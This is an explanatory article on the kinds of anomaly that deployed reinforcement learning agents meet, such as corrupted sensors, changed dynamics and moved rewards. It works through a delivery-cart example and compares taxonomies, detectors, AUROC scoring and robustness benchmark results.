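# Types of anomaly met by deployed reinforcement learning agents, and which detectors can see them

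## The agent's loop with its environment, and what counts as an anomaly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Developers have trained such agents to play video games, control robots and drive cars. The conditions an agent meets in deployment seldom match its training exactly. A sensor may wear out, someone may lay a new floor, or an unfamiliar vehicle may appear on the route. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) expect such mismatches to be the rule for real systems, because nobody can recreate every possible situation in training. Here, an anomaly is a change, relative to training, in the process that produces the agent's observations, transitions or rewards.

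### One step of the loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to its next state and issues a reward, which is a single number.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. This includes a robot's motors and sensing hardware, as well as the computation of the reward. A broken sensor is therefore a change in the agent's environment, even if the robot's surroundings have not changed.

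For example, an agent might control a delivery cart in a corridor 10 metres long, with a depot at metre 0 and a delivery bay at metre 10. The cart accepts five commands: forward 1 metre, back 1 metre, wait, load and unload. A wheel counter measures its position, a switch registers whether it carries a parcel, and a proximity sensor detects whether the next metre in the direction of travel is clear. A door across the corridor at metre 4 opens and shuts on a timer. A second cart works in the same corridor. The carts have room to pass each other everywhere except in the doorway, where the second cart always gives way. Unloading a parcel at the bay earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. In one step of the loop, with the cart at metre 6 carrying a parcel, the counter reads 6, the agent commands "forward", the cart rolls to metre 7, and the reward is 0.

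### The decision process and the frozen policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward rule. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. If the cart's motor fails to engage on 2 forward commands in 100, then "forward" at metre 6 leads to metre 7 with probability 0.98 and leaves the cart at metre 6 with probability 0.02.

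"Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine these probabilities. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state. For the cart, the state has to include the door's timer, because what happens next depends on whether a closed door is about to open or has just shut.

The cart cannot read that timer. If it stands at metre 3 and the proximity sensor registers an obstacle, the door may be shut or the second cart may be in the doorway. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) models such cases with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the Markov decision process a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework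 for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form, p(o | s), in which the observation depends only on the state.

A model needs an observation function to represent sensor faults as a separate kind of anomaly. In the textbook chapter, raw sensor readings can serve as the state. Under that description, a faulty wheel counter would look like a change in the transition rule.

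An agent that cannot see the whole state needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which a robot moves along a corridor of four cells and can recognise only the goal, the third cell. Commands to go east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise send the robot the opposite way. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three cells. If it commands "east" and does not find the goal, it should assign a probability of 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. If a second "east" also fails to reach the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to about 0.74. These calculations all depend on the 0.9 success rate. If the motors deteriorated after training, the robot would keep computing precise estimates of its position from a success rate that was no longer correct.

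A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Under a good policy, the loaded cart goes forward until the counter reads 10 and unloads, the empty cart goes back until the counter reads 0 and loads, and the cart waits if anything blocks its way. A frozen policy is one that developers no longer update during deployment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for anomaly detectors, uses a frozen policy, with the same trained controller flying a simulated lunar lander in every run, clean or faulty. Freezing the policy removes one source of confusion, since continued learning would itself alter the agent's record. The agent's behaviour can still change, however, because some agents, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, adapt through their memory of recent interaction while their parameters stay the same.

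### Five anomalies for one cart

| Type of anomaly | In training | After onset |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor | The wheel counter reads the true position | The counter reads 2 metres too high |
| Changed dynamics | "Forward" moves the cart 98 times in 100 | A thick carpet covers the floor, and "forward" moves the cart half the time |
| Changed reward | Unloading at metre 10 earns 1 | The dispatcher moves the bay: unloading at metre 7 earns 1, at metre 10 nothing |
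| New object | The corridor holds a door and two carts | A ladder stands across metre 6 |
| Changed behaviour of another agent | The second cart gives way at the door | The second cart drives straight through |

The table's rows can overlap. The ladder is a new object, but it also changes what "forward" does at metre 5, so it could also be classed as changed dynamics. Researchers have sorted such cases by whether the sensing or the world changed, by which component of the decision process changed, or by which entity is new, and these schemes do not always agree.

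### How one fault spreads

An agent's policy helps produce its future inputs, which is the main reason Mittag and colleagues give for treating anomaly detection in reinforcement learning as a separate problem. An image classifier can also meet inputs unlike those it trained on, but a blurred photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

Suppose the cart's counter starts to read 2 metres too high. At metre 8 it reads 10, so the cart unloads the parcel onto the corridor floor and earns nothing. The cart then drives back empty until its proximity sensor registers the depot wall. The counter still reads 2 there, and because the policy is to wait when the way is blocked, the cart stays there for good. In training, it never stood empty at a reading of 2 with the way back blocked, and no parcel ever lay at metre 8. The fault only added 2 to one number, but the agent's own commands then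 led to both of these new situations. Müller and colleagues give another example, in which an agent drives over a shelf that someone has moved, and the fallen products then block its way and damage it.

OOD-RL-Bench applies motor and dynamics faults to the running simulation, so their effects unfold as they would in reality. It adds sensor faults to the recording of a clean run after the run has ended. This is simpler and gives an exact clean copy for comparison, but the policy never acts on the false readings. If a cart were tested this way, the recording would show a shifted counter, but the cart would still have delivered every parcel to metre 10.

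### Anomalous, out-of-distribution, non-stationary

Papers mix several terms for these changes, including "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and "non-stationary". "OOD" describes conditions or data that differ from those represented in training, while "non-stationary" describes a process whose rules change during the interaction. Neither term identifies what changed. Wibowo and colleagues use "OOD" when comparing training with deployment and "non-stationary" when comparing the moments before and after a change.

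The carpet example shows that a floor can be OOD, non-stationary, or both. If workmen lay the carpet the night before the cart's first working day and leave it there, the floor is OOD but stationary, and the anomaly begins at the first step. If they lay it at noon, the floor is both OOD and non-stationary. If the trainers had repeatedly laid and removed carpets throughout training, a carpet laid at noon would still make the floor non-stationary, but it would be neither OOD nor an anomaly.

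Variation alone is not an anomaly either. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene differs at every step, but the transition dynamics stay the same. They would change if the obstacles began to move randomly or two cells at a time. The cart's door, which opens and shuts on a timer, also follows a fixed rule, so its movement is not an anomaly.

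It also matters whether "OOD" refers to conditions or to data. Three failed forward commands in a row have a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million, so the training data may well contain no such run. If one occurs in deployment, the data are unfamiliar although no rule has changed. Conversely, a counter that lags one step behind is a changed rule, but it produces only readings that the cart has met many times before.

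Müller and colleagues define the detection task formally. They assume a hidden context that determines the state space and the transition dynamics, and they divide all contexts into normal and anomalous ones. The detector cannot observe the context directly, and it needs a density that is higher for every normal context than for any anomalous one. Their definition lets the context change during an episode, but it leaves out rewards, so the dispatcher who moves the delivery bay would not cause an anomaly under it. The definition above is deliberately wider. Müller and colleagues also stress that an anomaly need not be dangerous. The carpet, for example, only slows the cart.

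### Mistakes made in training

A cart can also perform badly because its developers made an error. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) sorts the programming faults found in 761 questions and bug reports from developers into 11 types. In an example of one type, a developer was training an agent on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing exercise, and its reward stuck at a mediocre level. The developer had forgotten to make the agent try random actions, so it always took the action its network rated highest and never gathered the experience it needed. *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adds further faults to the catalogue, such as reward functions that leave part of the agent's behaviour uncovered.

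In all these cases the environment has not changed. Returning the agent to its training conditions removes the effects of an anomaly but not those of a programming fault. A detector that learns from the agent's ordinary runs is also unsuited to finding such faults, because it would learn the bad behaviour as normal. Nikanjam and colleagues look for them in the source code instead. In a test on 21 faulty programs, 15 of which they had made themselves, their checking program found 75% of the faults and made no false reports.

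The later catalogue, by Thomas and colleagues, includes a borderline case in which someone has wrongly set the agent to choose actions deterministically, or wrongly set it to choose them at random, when the trained policy runs. This mistake can first take effect in deployment, and in the record it might look much like an anomaly. But it falls outside the definition because the environment still produces observations, transitions and rewards as before.

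### What a detector does

A detector works from a record of observations, commanded actions and, where available, rewards. Rewards are often unavailable, and Müller and colleagues leave them out of the problem, noting that computing them may require human supervision or costly monitoring equipment. Commanded actions can differ from the actions carried out. When Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator, the action log contains the policy's commands, and they record what the engine did separately, in the run's metadata.

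A detector first fits a model of normality to clean runs. OOD-RL-Bench uses 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps each. The detector then scores every step of a new run, giving stranger steps higher scores, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The researchers also set this threshold from clean data. Most detectors in the suite use a high percentile of the clean scores, and one uses the highest score from a reserved set of clean steps. The detection delay is the number of steps from the anomaly's onset to the first alarm.

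A very simple detector would work for the carpet. It would count the failures among the last ten forward commands and raise an alarm at three. On the old floor, about 9 in 10,000 such windows contain three or more failures, compared with about 95 in 100 on the carpet. Because the motor sometimes fails on the old floor too, a single failure would not have been enough to show a change. Waiting for three makes the detector more reliable but delays the alarm somewhat.

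Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For example, say four normal windows score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the 3 being high by chance, and three carpet windows score 2, 5 and 6. The carpet window with 2 failures scores higher than three of the four normal windows, and the other two score higher than all four. The carpet window therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, giving an AUROC of 11/12, or about 0.92. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and one that ranked every carpet window above every normal one would get 1.

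The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show how well the detector would perform in service, where it needs an alarm threshold. With the threshold at three, the same seven windows give one false alarm and one miss. Raising it to four removes the false alarm but not the miss. Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a day. A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores flags 1 normal step in 100, so a cart that makes 10,000 normal steps a day would raise about 100 false alarms.

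## Two classes: corrupted sensing and changed dynamics

A common scheme in detection research divides anomalies into corrupted sensing, where the agent's view of the world has changed, and changed dynamics, where the world itself has. The cart's faulty wheel counter corrupts its sensing, and the carpet in its corridor changes its dynamics. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) turned this division into test cases that later papers still draw on.

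### Eight injected anomalies

Danesh and Fern trained a policy for each of seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a four-legged robot walk, and recorded 10,000 normal runs per task. For each type of anomaly, they recorded 1,000 more runs in which the frozen policy faced the normal task until a random step and an altered version after that. The alteration was either a sensor-injected anomaly, which corrupts the observations before the policy receives them, or a dynamics-injected anomaly, which changes the simulator's physics. The table gives the settings for the lunar lander, whose policy scored 213.5 on average without an anomaly.

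| Class | Anomaly | Change at onset | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-injected | Independent noise | Fresh random noise at every step (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 185.8 |
| Sensor-injected | Calibration failure | The sensor reports 3 times the true value | 148.3 |
| Sensor-injected | Sensor drift | Noise that starts very small and grows as the run goes on | 129.3 |
| Sensor-injected | Sensor shutdown | The sensor reports zero | 124.4 |
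| Dynamics-injected | Wind from the left | Half the commands to steer left do nothing, and commands to steer right act more strongly | 117.1 |
| Dynamics-injected | Wind from the right | The mirror image | 117.8 |
| Dynamics-injected | Changed gravity | A value between 9 and 10 replaces the normal 9.8 | 100.5 |
| Dynamics-injected | Changed components | The main engine, the side engines or both get a new random power | 81.0 |

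The lander steers by its sensor readings, so a sensor fault also changes where it flies. Danesh and Fern kept the anomalies mild because an immediate crash would be too easy to detect. A sensor fault affects at most 20% of the readings, or one of the lander's eight.

Every dynamics change reduced the lander's reward more than any sensor fault did, and the same was true in five of the other six tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, a running robot, which lost more reward to sensor drift than to wind or changed gravity. The researchers chose the size of each anomaly separately for each task, so these losses don't show that changed dynamics are more harmful in general.

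The wind tests alter the agent's commands rather than simulate moving air. For the lander, the simulator ignores some commands and strengthens others. In tasks with continuous controls, it adds a value to each command. Both are actuator faults, so the dynamics class already includes faults in the agent's own machinery as well as changes in its surroundings.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Danesh and Fern use the phrase "out-of-distribution dynamics" for all eight anomalies, but it fits the sensor faults poorly because they don't change the physics. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) proposed new names for the two classes in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the underlying dynamics. If it hides part of the state, it also turns the Markov decision process into a partially observable one.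 A semantic anomaly changes the transition function, p(s′ | s, a). Generalized out-of-distribution detection is the task of detecting any anomaly in the environment, of either class.

Nasvytis and colleagues also built two kinds of test environment that add the same sort of noise at different points in the loop. In the sensory version, the simulator computes the next state correctly and then adds noise to what the agent observes. In the semantic version, the simulator adds noise to the state itself and computes the next state from that noisy state.

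Suppose the noise is 1 metre at one step and zero at the next, and the delivery cart commands "forward" twice from metre 6. If the noise is in the observation, the cart rolls to metre 7 while the counter reads 8, then to metre 8, where the counter also reads 8. If the noise is in the state, something shoves the cart to metre 7 before it moves, so it arrives at metre 8 and then metre 9, and the counter is right both times. The counter's error lasts only one step, but the shove still leaves the cart 1 metre further along after the noise has returned to zero.

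The agents in these tests had already trained with noise of the same strength. The anomaly was that the noise at each step began to depend on its value one or two steps earlier, as a smudge on a camera lens distorts one image after another. This fits the definition of a semantic anomaly only loosely, because the earlier noise has to count as part of the state, as the door's timer does.

### How a term for labels came to describe physics

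The names come from research on classifiers, which assign a label such as "hot dog" to an input such as a photograph. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of labels, P(Y). A semantic shift changes P(Y), for instance by adding new classes, and P(X) changes with it. If a hot-dog detector learned from photographs, a sketch of a hot dog is a covariate shift and a photograph of a cat is a semantic shift. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shifts "sensory" and that of label shifts "semantic".

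In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) applied the word "semantic" to reinforcement learning, arguing that a semantic perturbation should shift the transition function, either by changing the dynamics or by introducing "new semantic concepts". They counted only severe perturbations of this kind as out-of-distribution and treated sensor noise as a covariate shift, which existing methods for noisy sensors could handle.

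Nasvytis and colleagues objected that this left researchers without a proper term for detecting anomalies in the observations. Their example is a self-driving car in a hailstorm. The ice distorts the camera images and makes the road slippery, and a good detector should pick up both effects.

They also made a more serious charge, that some recent papers inaccurately described how their anomalies change the decision process. Their appendix doesn't support this. In it, they criticise the vocabulary of Danesh and Fern and of Haider and colleagues, but they don't identify an experiment in which someone injected one kind of anomaly and reported another.

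Half of Danesh and Fern's eight anomaly types change the dynamics. Haider and colleagues mistakenly write that the anomalies were built solely from observational noise, and Nasvytis and colleagues say much the same when they review earlier work, although their appendix correctly reports the changes to the dynamics.

### The case for two classes

The two classes, whatever they are called, match the anomalies engineers can inject and test. A simulator computes a state and then passes an observation to the agent, so a tester can corrupt the observation or alter the physics and know which kind of anomaly each run contains.

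The division also separates faulty instruments from changes in the world, which need different repairs. Recalibrating the wheel counter would fix the cart, because its old policy still suits the corridor. Recalibration wouldn't help on the carpet, where every instrument is accurate, so the developers would have to accept slower deliveries, retrain the policy or remove the carpet.

In principle, the class depends on whether each next state, given the true state and the command, still has the same probability as in training. For the cart with the faulty counter, it does. The cart leaves parcels in the wrong place, but "forward" works as well as before. However, checking this requires knowing the true state, and a deployed agent may have only its own record.

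### What "semantic" can mean without labels

Reinforcement learning has no labels, as both Haider and colleagues and Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge. Haider and colleagues point out that an observation may have no single correct action to use in place of a label, since many different policies can be equally good.

Even where there is a correct action to serve as the label, the analogy fails. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of classifier research, defines a covariate shift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given input, unchanged. In training, the right action for a loaded cart at a reading of 10 was to unload. Once the counter reads 2 metres too high, the right action at that reading is to go forward. The correct label for the same input has changed, so the faulty counter doesn't cause a covariate shift in this sense. If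 actions are treated as labels, the sensor fault looks more like a semantic shift than the carpet does, because the carpet doesn't change any correct action.

The next state is a better substitute for the label. If the input is the current state and action, and the label is the next state, the carpet does change P(Y | X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines semantic shift by the relationship between input and target, and changed dynamics fit that definition well. A "semantic" anomaly is then a change in what the agent's actions do.

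Many classifier researchers use "semantic" differently. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), pure semantic shift means meeting new categories, such as a bicycle the system never learned to recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise ties the term to labels and gives a new class as its example. Changing the lander's gravity from 9.8 to 10 adds no new category, but it is a semantic anomaly as Nasvytis and colleagues use the term.

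Within reinforcement learning itself, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) give "semantic shift" another meaning. In *RobustRLlib*, a software library for training and testing robust agents, they use the term for changes in appearance or in the relations among visual cues, objects and goals, and they put changed dynamics in a separate class. If the cart had a camera and someone replaced the white corridor lights with yellow ones, Chen and colleagues would call this a semantic shift, but it would be a sensory anomaly under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues. "Changed dynamics" is therefore a safer name than "semantic anomaly".

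### Rewards, new objects and other agents

When the dispatcher moves the delivery bay, the reward changes, but the counter stays accurate and every command moves the cart as before, so the anomaly is neither sensory nor semantic. Nasvytis and colleagues include a reward function in their description of the decision process, but neither of their two classes refers to it. Changed rewards might still fall within the task of generalized detection, which covers any type of anomaly.

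*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different pair of classes that does mention rewards. Its "environment-based" class covers deployment in an environment whose transition or reward function differs from the one in training. But the paper then assumes that each state's reward stays the same, which excludes the case of the moved bay.

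Prashant and colleagues' "state-based" class covers cases where the agent is uncertain even though its environment may not have changed, such as when the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. The sensory and semantic classes exclude these cases because no rule has changed. Prashant and colleagues also put disturbances to an agent's inputs in the same class as changes to its surroundings, so their scheme does not distinguish a faulty sensor from a new floor.

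A new object can cause either a sensory anomaly or a change in dynamics. The ladder changes the dynamics because it blocks the cart. A poster on the wall would change a camera's images without affecting how the cart moves, so by the definition above it is a sensory anomaly, even though the camera works perfectly. In classifier research, the same poster could be a standard example of semantic shift, because it belongs to a new category.

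If the second cart stops giving way at the door, that would count as changed dynamics. The second cart is part of the first cart's environment, and its behaviour helps determine what happens after the first cart chooses "forward". Danesh and Fern mention the behaviour of other actors as one reason conditions change after deployment, but they don't test it with any of their eight anomalies.

As a result, the dynamics class contains the carpet, the ladder, the other cart and any fault in the cart's own motor. Even with a detector that reliably reported "changed dynamics", a technician wouldn't know which of these to look for.

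### Later use of the scheme

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which presents a fast anomaly detector, keeps the sensory and semantic classes and the term "generalized out-of-distribution detection". It also counts corrupted actions as semantic anomalies, which confirms that actuator faults belong in that class. Its adoption of the scheme isn't fully independent, because Christian Schroeder de Witt co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed the definitions.

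Other recent work uses finer divisions. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues mention the two classes when they review earlier research, but they choose their own nine anomalies to cover sensor, temporal, action, transition and distributional channels. One of the nine, the "regime switch", shows that the two classes can be hard to apply. It represents a sudden move into new operating conditions, which sounds like a change in the world. But the program produces it by shifting and spreading out the recorded observations after the run has ended, so the dynamics never change and the anomaly is technically corrupted sensing.

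*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) cites the work that defined the sensory and semantic classes but lists three kinds of change: corrupted observations, faults in carrying out actions, and changed transition dynamics. The robustness library by Chen and colleagues also has separate classes for rewards or costs and for delays in the control loop.

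## One class for each component of the decision process

A finer scheme has one class for each part of the Markov decision process. In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) proposed sorting changes by five elements: the states, the actions, the reward function, the transition function and the starting distribution, which gives the probability of each first state. They had found it hard to draw clear boundaries in safety problems using existing concepts such as robustness, domain adaptation and OOD detection.

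They tried the scheme on a warehouse vehicle that has to reach its destination without a collision, and listed seven hazards absent from its training. Each hazard involved one or two elements of the decision process. Workers getting in the vehicle's way involved two, for example, while a changed layout, an unusual starting position and noisy sensors each involved one.

The five elements do not include an observation function. The vehicle's agent observes the state itself, so sensor noise has to count as a change in one of the five. Haider and colleagues expected that isolating a hazard would make it easier to detect and handle, but they treated detection as a separate problem.

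### Disruptions at each stage of the loop

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts disruptions to observations in a separate class. The software has more than sixty simulated tasks for training and testing robust policies, and a tester can insert three "disruptors" into the agent's loop. The observation-disruptor changes the state or the reward before the agent receives it. The action-disruptor changes the action after the policy has chosen it. The environment-disruptor changes the transition dynamics or the reward function.

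For the delivery cart, the faulty wheel counter would be an observation disruption and the carpet an environment disruption. A loose cable that turns some "forward" commands into "wait" would be an action disruption. Under the two-class scheme, the cable and the carpet both count as changed dynamics.

Rewards appear in two of the three classes. The dispatcher changes the reward function by moving the delivery bay, whereas a clerk who enters the wrong number for a correct delivery changes only the observed reward.

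Gu and colleagues divide the broad environment class into two kinds of disturbance. An "internal dynamic shift" alters the robot, for instance by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, while an "external disturbance" alters its workspace, for instance by adding wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way. This distinction would help a technician decide whether to inspect the cart or the corridor. Testers can also combine disruptors and set each one to act at any step or episode, in training or only afterwards.

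### Five factors in one step

Wibowo and colleagues derive their classes from the probability of everything that happens in a single step. A step involves a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. The probability of the whole combination is a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

With the chain rule of probability, we can write any joint probability as a product of this kind, but the last two factors would be p(s′ | s, o, a) and p(r | s, o, a, s′). Wibowo and colleagues remove the observation from both by assuming that the next state and the reward depend on the true state and the action, not on the sensor readings. A false reading can therefore send the cart to the wrong place only by changing the policy's command.

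Suppose half of the cart's training runs began with the loaded cart at metre 0, leaving aside the door and the second cart. In one possible first step, the loaded cart starts at metre 0, the counter reads 0, the policy commands "forward", the cart rolls to metre 1 and the reward is 0. The probability of this combination is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.49. On the carpet, the probability of rolling to metre 1 falls to 0.5, and the product falls to 0.25. If the counter reads 2 metres too high, the probability that it reads 0 at metre 0 is 0, so the product is also 0.

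Each factor is a possible source of change. The table lists the factors in the order they appear in the formula, with the changes that Wibowo and colleagues made in an experiment on a simulated grid.

| Component | Example for the cart | Change in the grid experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | Runs begin at metre 5 | The agent starts on the right side of the grid, no longer at the bottom |
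| Observation mechanism | The counter reads 2 metres too high | The agent's view of its surroundings shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's calculations | The program rounds the policy's outputs to a fixed step size |
| Transition dynamics | A carpet covers the floor | Obstacles that stood still move one cell per step |
| Reward mechanism | The dispatcher moves the bay | The penalty for hitting an obstacle shrinks from 10 to 1, the prize for reaching the goal also shrinks from 10 to 1, and each move costs more |

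The state is a separate source of anomalies only at the start of a run. Each later state results from the previous step, so a cart reaching unfamiliar places because of the carpet is not a case of initial-state shift.

Wibowo and colleagues define a distributional shift as a change in the joint probability for given policy parameters, so a change in the policy's choices due to further training doesn't count. The change also has to affect situations that occur. Laying a carpet in a storeroom that the cart never enters doesn't alter the joint probability. If several components change at once, their effects can't cancel out in the joint probability of all five variables, but they can in the observations alone, as when a mirrored camera offsets a reversal of the starting side.

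### What changed, when it changed and what followed

Wibowo and colleagues want researchers to state three things about a shift, including the component it affects and its timing. They call the timing the interaction regime, and they add a combined regime to the OOD and non-stationary ones. The combined regime fits the carpet laid at noon and the tests by Danesh and Fern.

The remaining item is the effects that can be observed afterwards, such as different routes, unfamiliar states or lower rewards. Some researchers define distributional shift by such effects, for example as a mismatch between the states in a training dataset and the states that the trained policy visits. Wibowo and colleagues object that ordinary learning can produce that mismatch even when the environment hasn't changed. In the cart example, the faulty counter is the only source, and the parcel on the corridor floor and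 the long wait at the depot are its effects.

This separation is easy in an experiment, where the tester knows what they altered. In deployment, operators may see only the effects, and Wibowo and colleagues accept that their taxonomy can't then determine the source. For such cases they suggest comparing average performance before and after a suspected change, though they add that even a clear fall would not prove that a shift had occurred.

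### The same policy on different hardware

Policy implementation is the component the other schemes lack. A trained policy is a set of numbers that a computer has to turn into actions. Engineers often store those numbers at lower precision to save memory or time (quantization), or remove parts of the network (pruning). Either step can change the action the agent selects for the same observation.

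Suppose the cart's network scores "forward" at 0.52 and "wait" at 0.49, and the policy picks the action with the higher score. If a new chip rounds the scores to one decimal place, both become 0.5. The cart might then stand still in front of an empty corridor, depending on how the program breaks ties.

The action-disruptor of Gu and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it alters an action after the policy has chosen it, whereas here the policy's command itself is different. Wibowo and colleagues class the change as a shift, but it isn't an anomaly as defined at the outset, because the environment still produces observations, transitions and rewards as it did in training. The change resembles the mistake of running a trained policy with its random choices switched on or off.

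### Whether robustness carries over

Researchers often describe a method as robust to "distributional shift" after testing one or two kinds of change. Wibowo and colleagues argue that such a result applies only to the changes tested, and support this with published benchmarks and their own experiment.

The RL-ViGen benchmark tests policies that work from camera images. Its Adroit tasks use a simulated robot hand, and each change comes in an easy and a hard version. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the six training methods that Wibowo and colleagues compare.

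| Method | In training (approximate) | New colours and textures, easy / hard | Moving background and lights, easy / hard | Moved camera, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 / 60 | 66 / 56 | 71 / 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 / 32 | 66 / 32 | 73 / 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 / 37 | 50 / 34 | 61 / 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 / 23 | 34 / 20 | 42 / 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.2 | 61 / 22 |

In the hard versions, PIE-G lost about 30% of its training success with new colours and 81% with a moved camera, while SGQN lost 64% and 43% respectively. Someone choosing between them on the colour test alone would pick PIE-G, which would perform poorly if the camera were later moved.

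Wibowo and colleagues read the training figures off published learning curves with a digitizing tool, so the percentage losses are approximate. The success rates under changed conditions don't depend on that step. PIE-G's success rate was 60 to SGQN's 32 with new colours, but 16 to SGQN's 51 with a moved camera. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the comparison. "Hard" doesn't denote the same amount of change in each column, so the reversal doesn't show that camera changes are worse than colour changes in general. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusions about statistical significance.

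The figures for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, come from Gu and colleagues, who trained a policy without noise using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They then added random noise to either the policy's observations or its actions.

| Noise during the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
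| On actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

It would be easy to conclude that this policy is much more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors. However, a standard deviation of 0.10 in a sensor reading and one of 0.10 in a motor command are different physical disturbances, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal numbers need not mean equal strength. The table does show that a score under action noise is a poor guide to the score under observation noise. (The same benchmark also has a reward-noise test, but it applied the noise during training, so its results don't belong in this comparison.)

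The grid experiment is the only one of the three that changes all five components in one environment. An agent moves through a 30 by 30 grid towards a goal, past ten obstacles, and observes only the cells around it. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents with DQN, A2C and PPO, changed one component after episode 250, and let the agents continue learning for another 150 episodes. The next table gives average success rates in per cent over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

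| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| After a change in the initial-state distribution | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| … in the observation mechanism | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| … in the policy implementation | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| … in the transition dynamics | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| … in the reward mechanism | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

DQN's success rate fell by more than half after the view shifted, while PPO's fell only slightly and then recovered to nearly the level of the PPO agents that met no change. When the obstacles began to move, PPO was affected most and DQN least. PPO was still learning when each change came, so its higher average after the shifted view and the rounding doesn't show that either change helped. With every algorithm, the agents that met no change did better on average than those that met any of the five changes.

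Wibowo and colleagues also calculate a "shift adaptation score" from 0 to 1, which rises with success after the change and falls with slower recovery. DQN scored highest after changes to the dynamics and the rewards, A2C after the change of starting side, and PPO after the shifted view and the rounding. But results varied widely between runs, and several of the gaps between algorithms are small by comparison.

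These agents kept learning, so the experiment measures adaptation and reveals little about a frozen policy. Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each change, before the agent could learn from it. This effect never exceeded 2 percentage points, but each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, which one new episode can't move by more than 2 points. A frozen policy might therefore fail at once and keep failing, and this measure would still drop by 2 points at most.

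The three sets of results support the warning about untested components. They also show that knowing which component changed is not enough to predict performance. In a driving simulator from RL-ViGen, agents trained with SVEA scored about 8% above their training level in mildly changed weather, but their score fell by 96% on unfamiliar road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues class both changes as initial-state shifts, so they ask researchers to report the particular change as well as the component.

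### Static and moving scenery

Colours and backgrounds are hard to classify under this scheme. Wibowo and colleagues assign scenery to the initial state if it stays fixed during a run, and to the transition dynamics if it moves or changes. They assign camera position and angle to the observation mechanism. If the cart had a camera, a poster hung overnight would be an initial-state shift, while a screen playing a video would change the transition dynamics. Under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, both would be sensory anomalies.

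Changes to the scenery should be classed separately from changes to the camera. If the state includes everything in the corridor, adding a poster changes the state, and a working camera still produces a correct image of it. The Adroit results fit this division, since PIE-G and SGQN swapped ranks when the camera moved.

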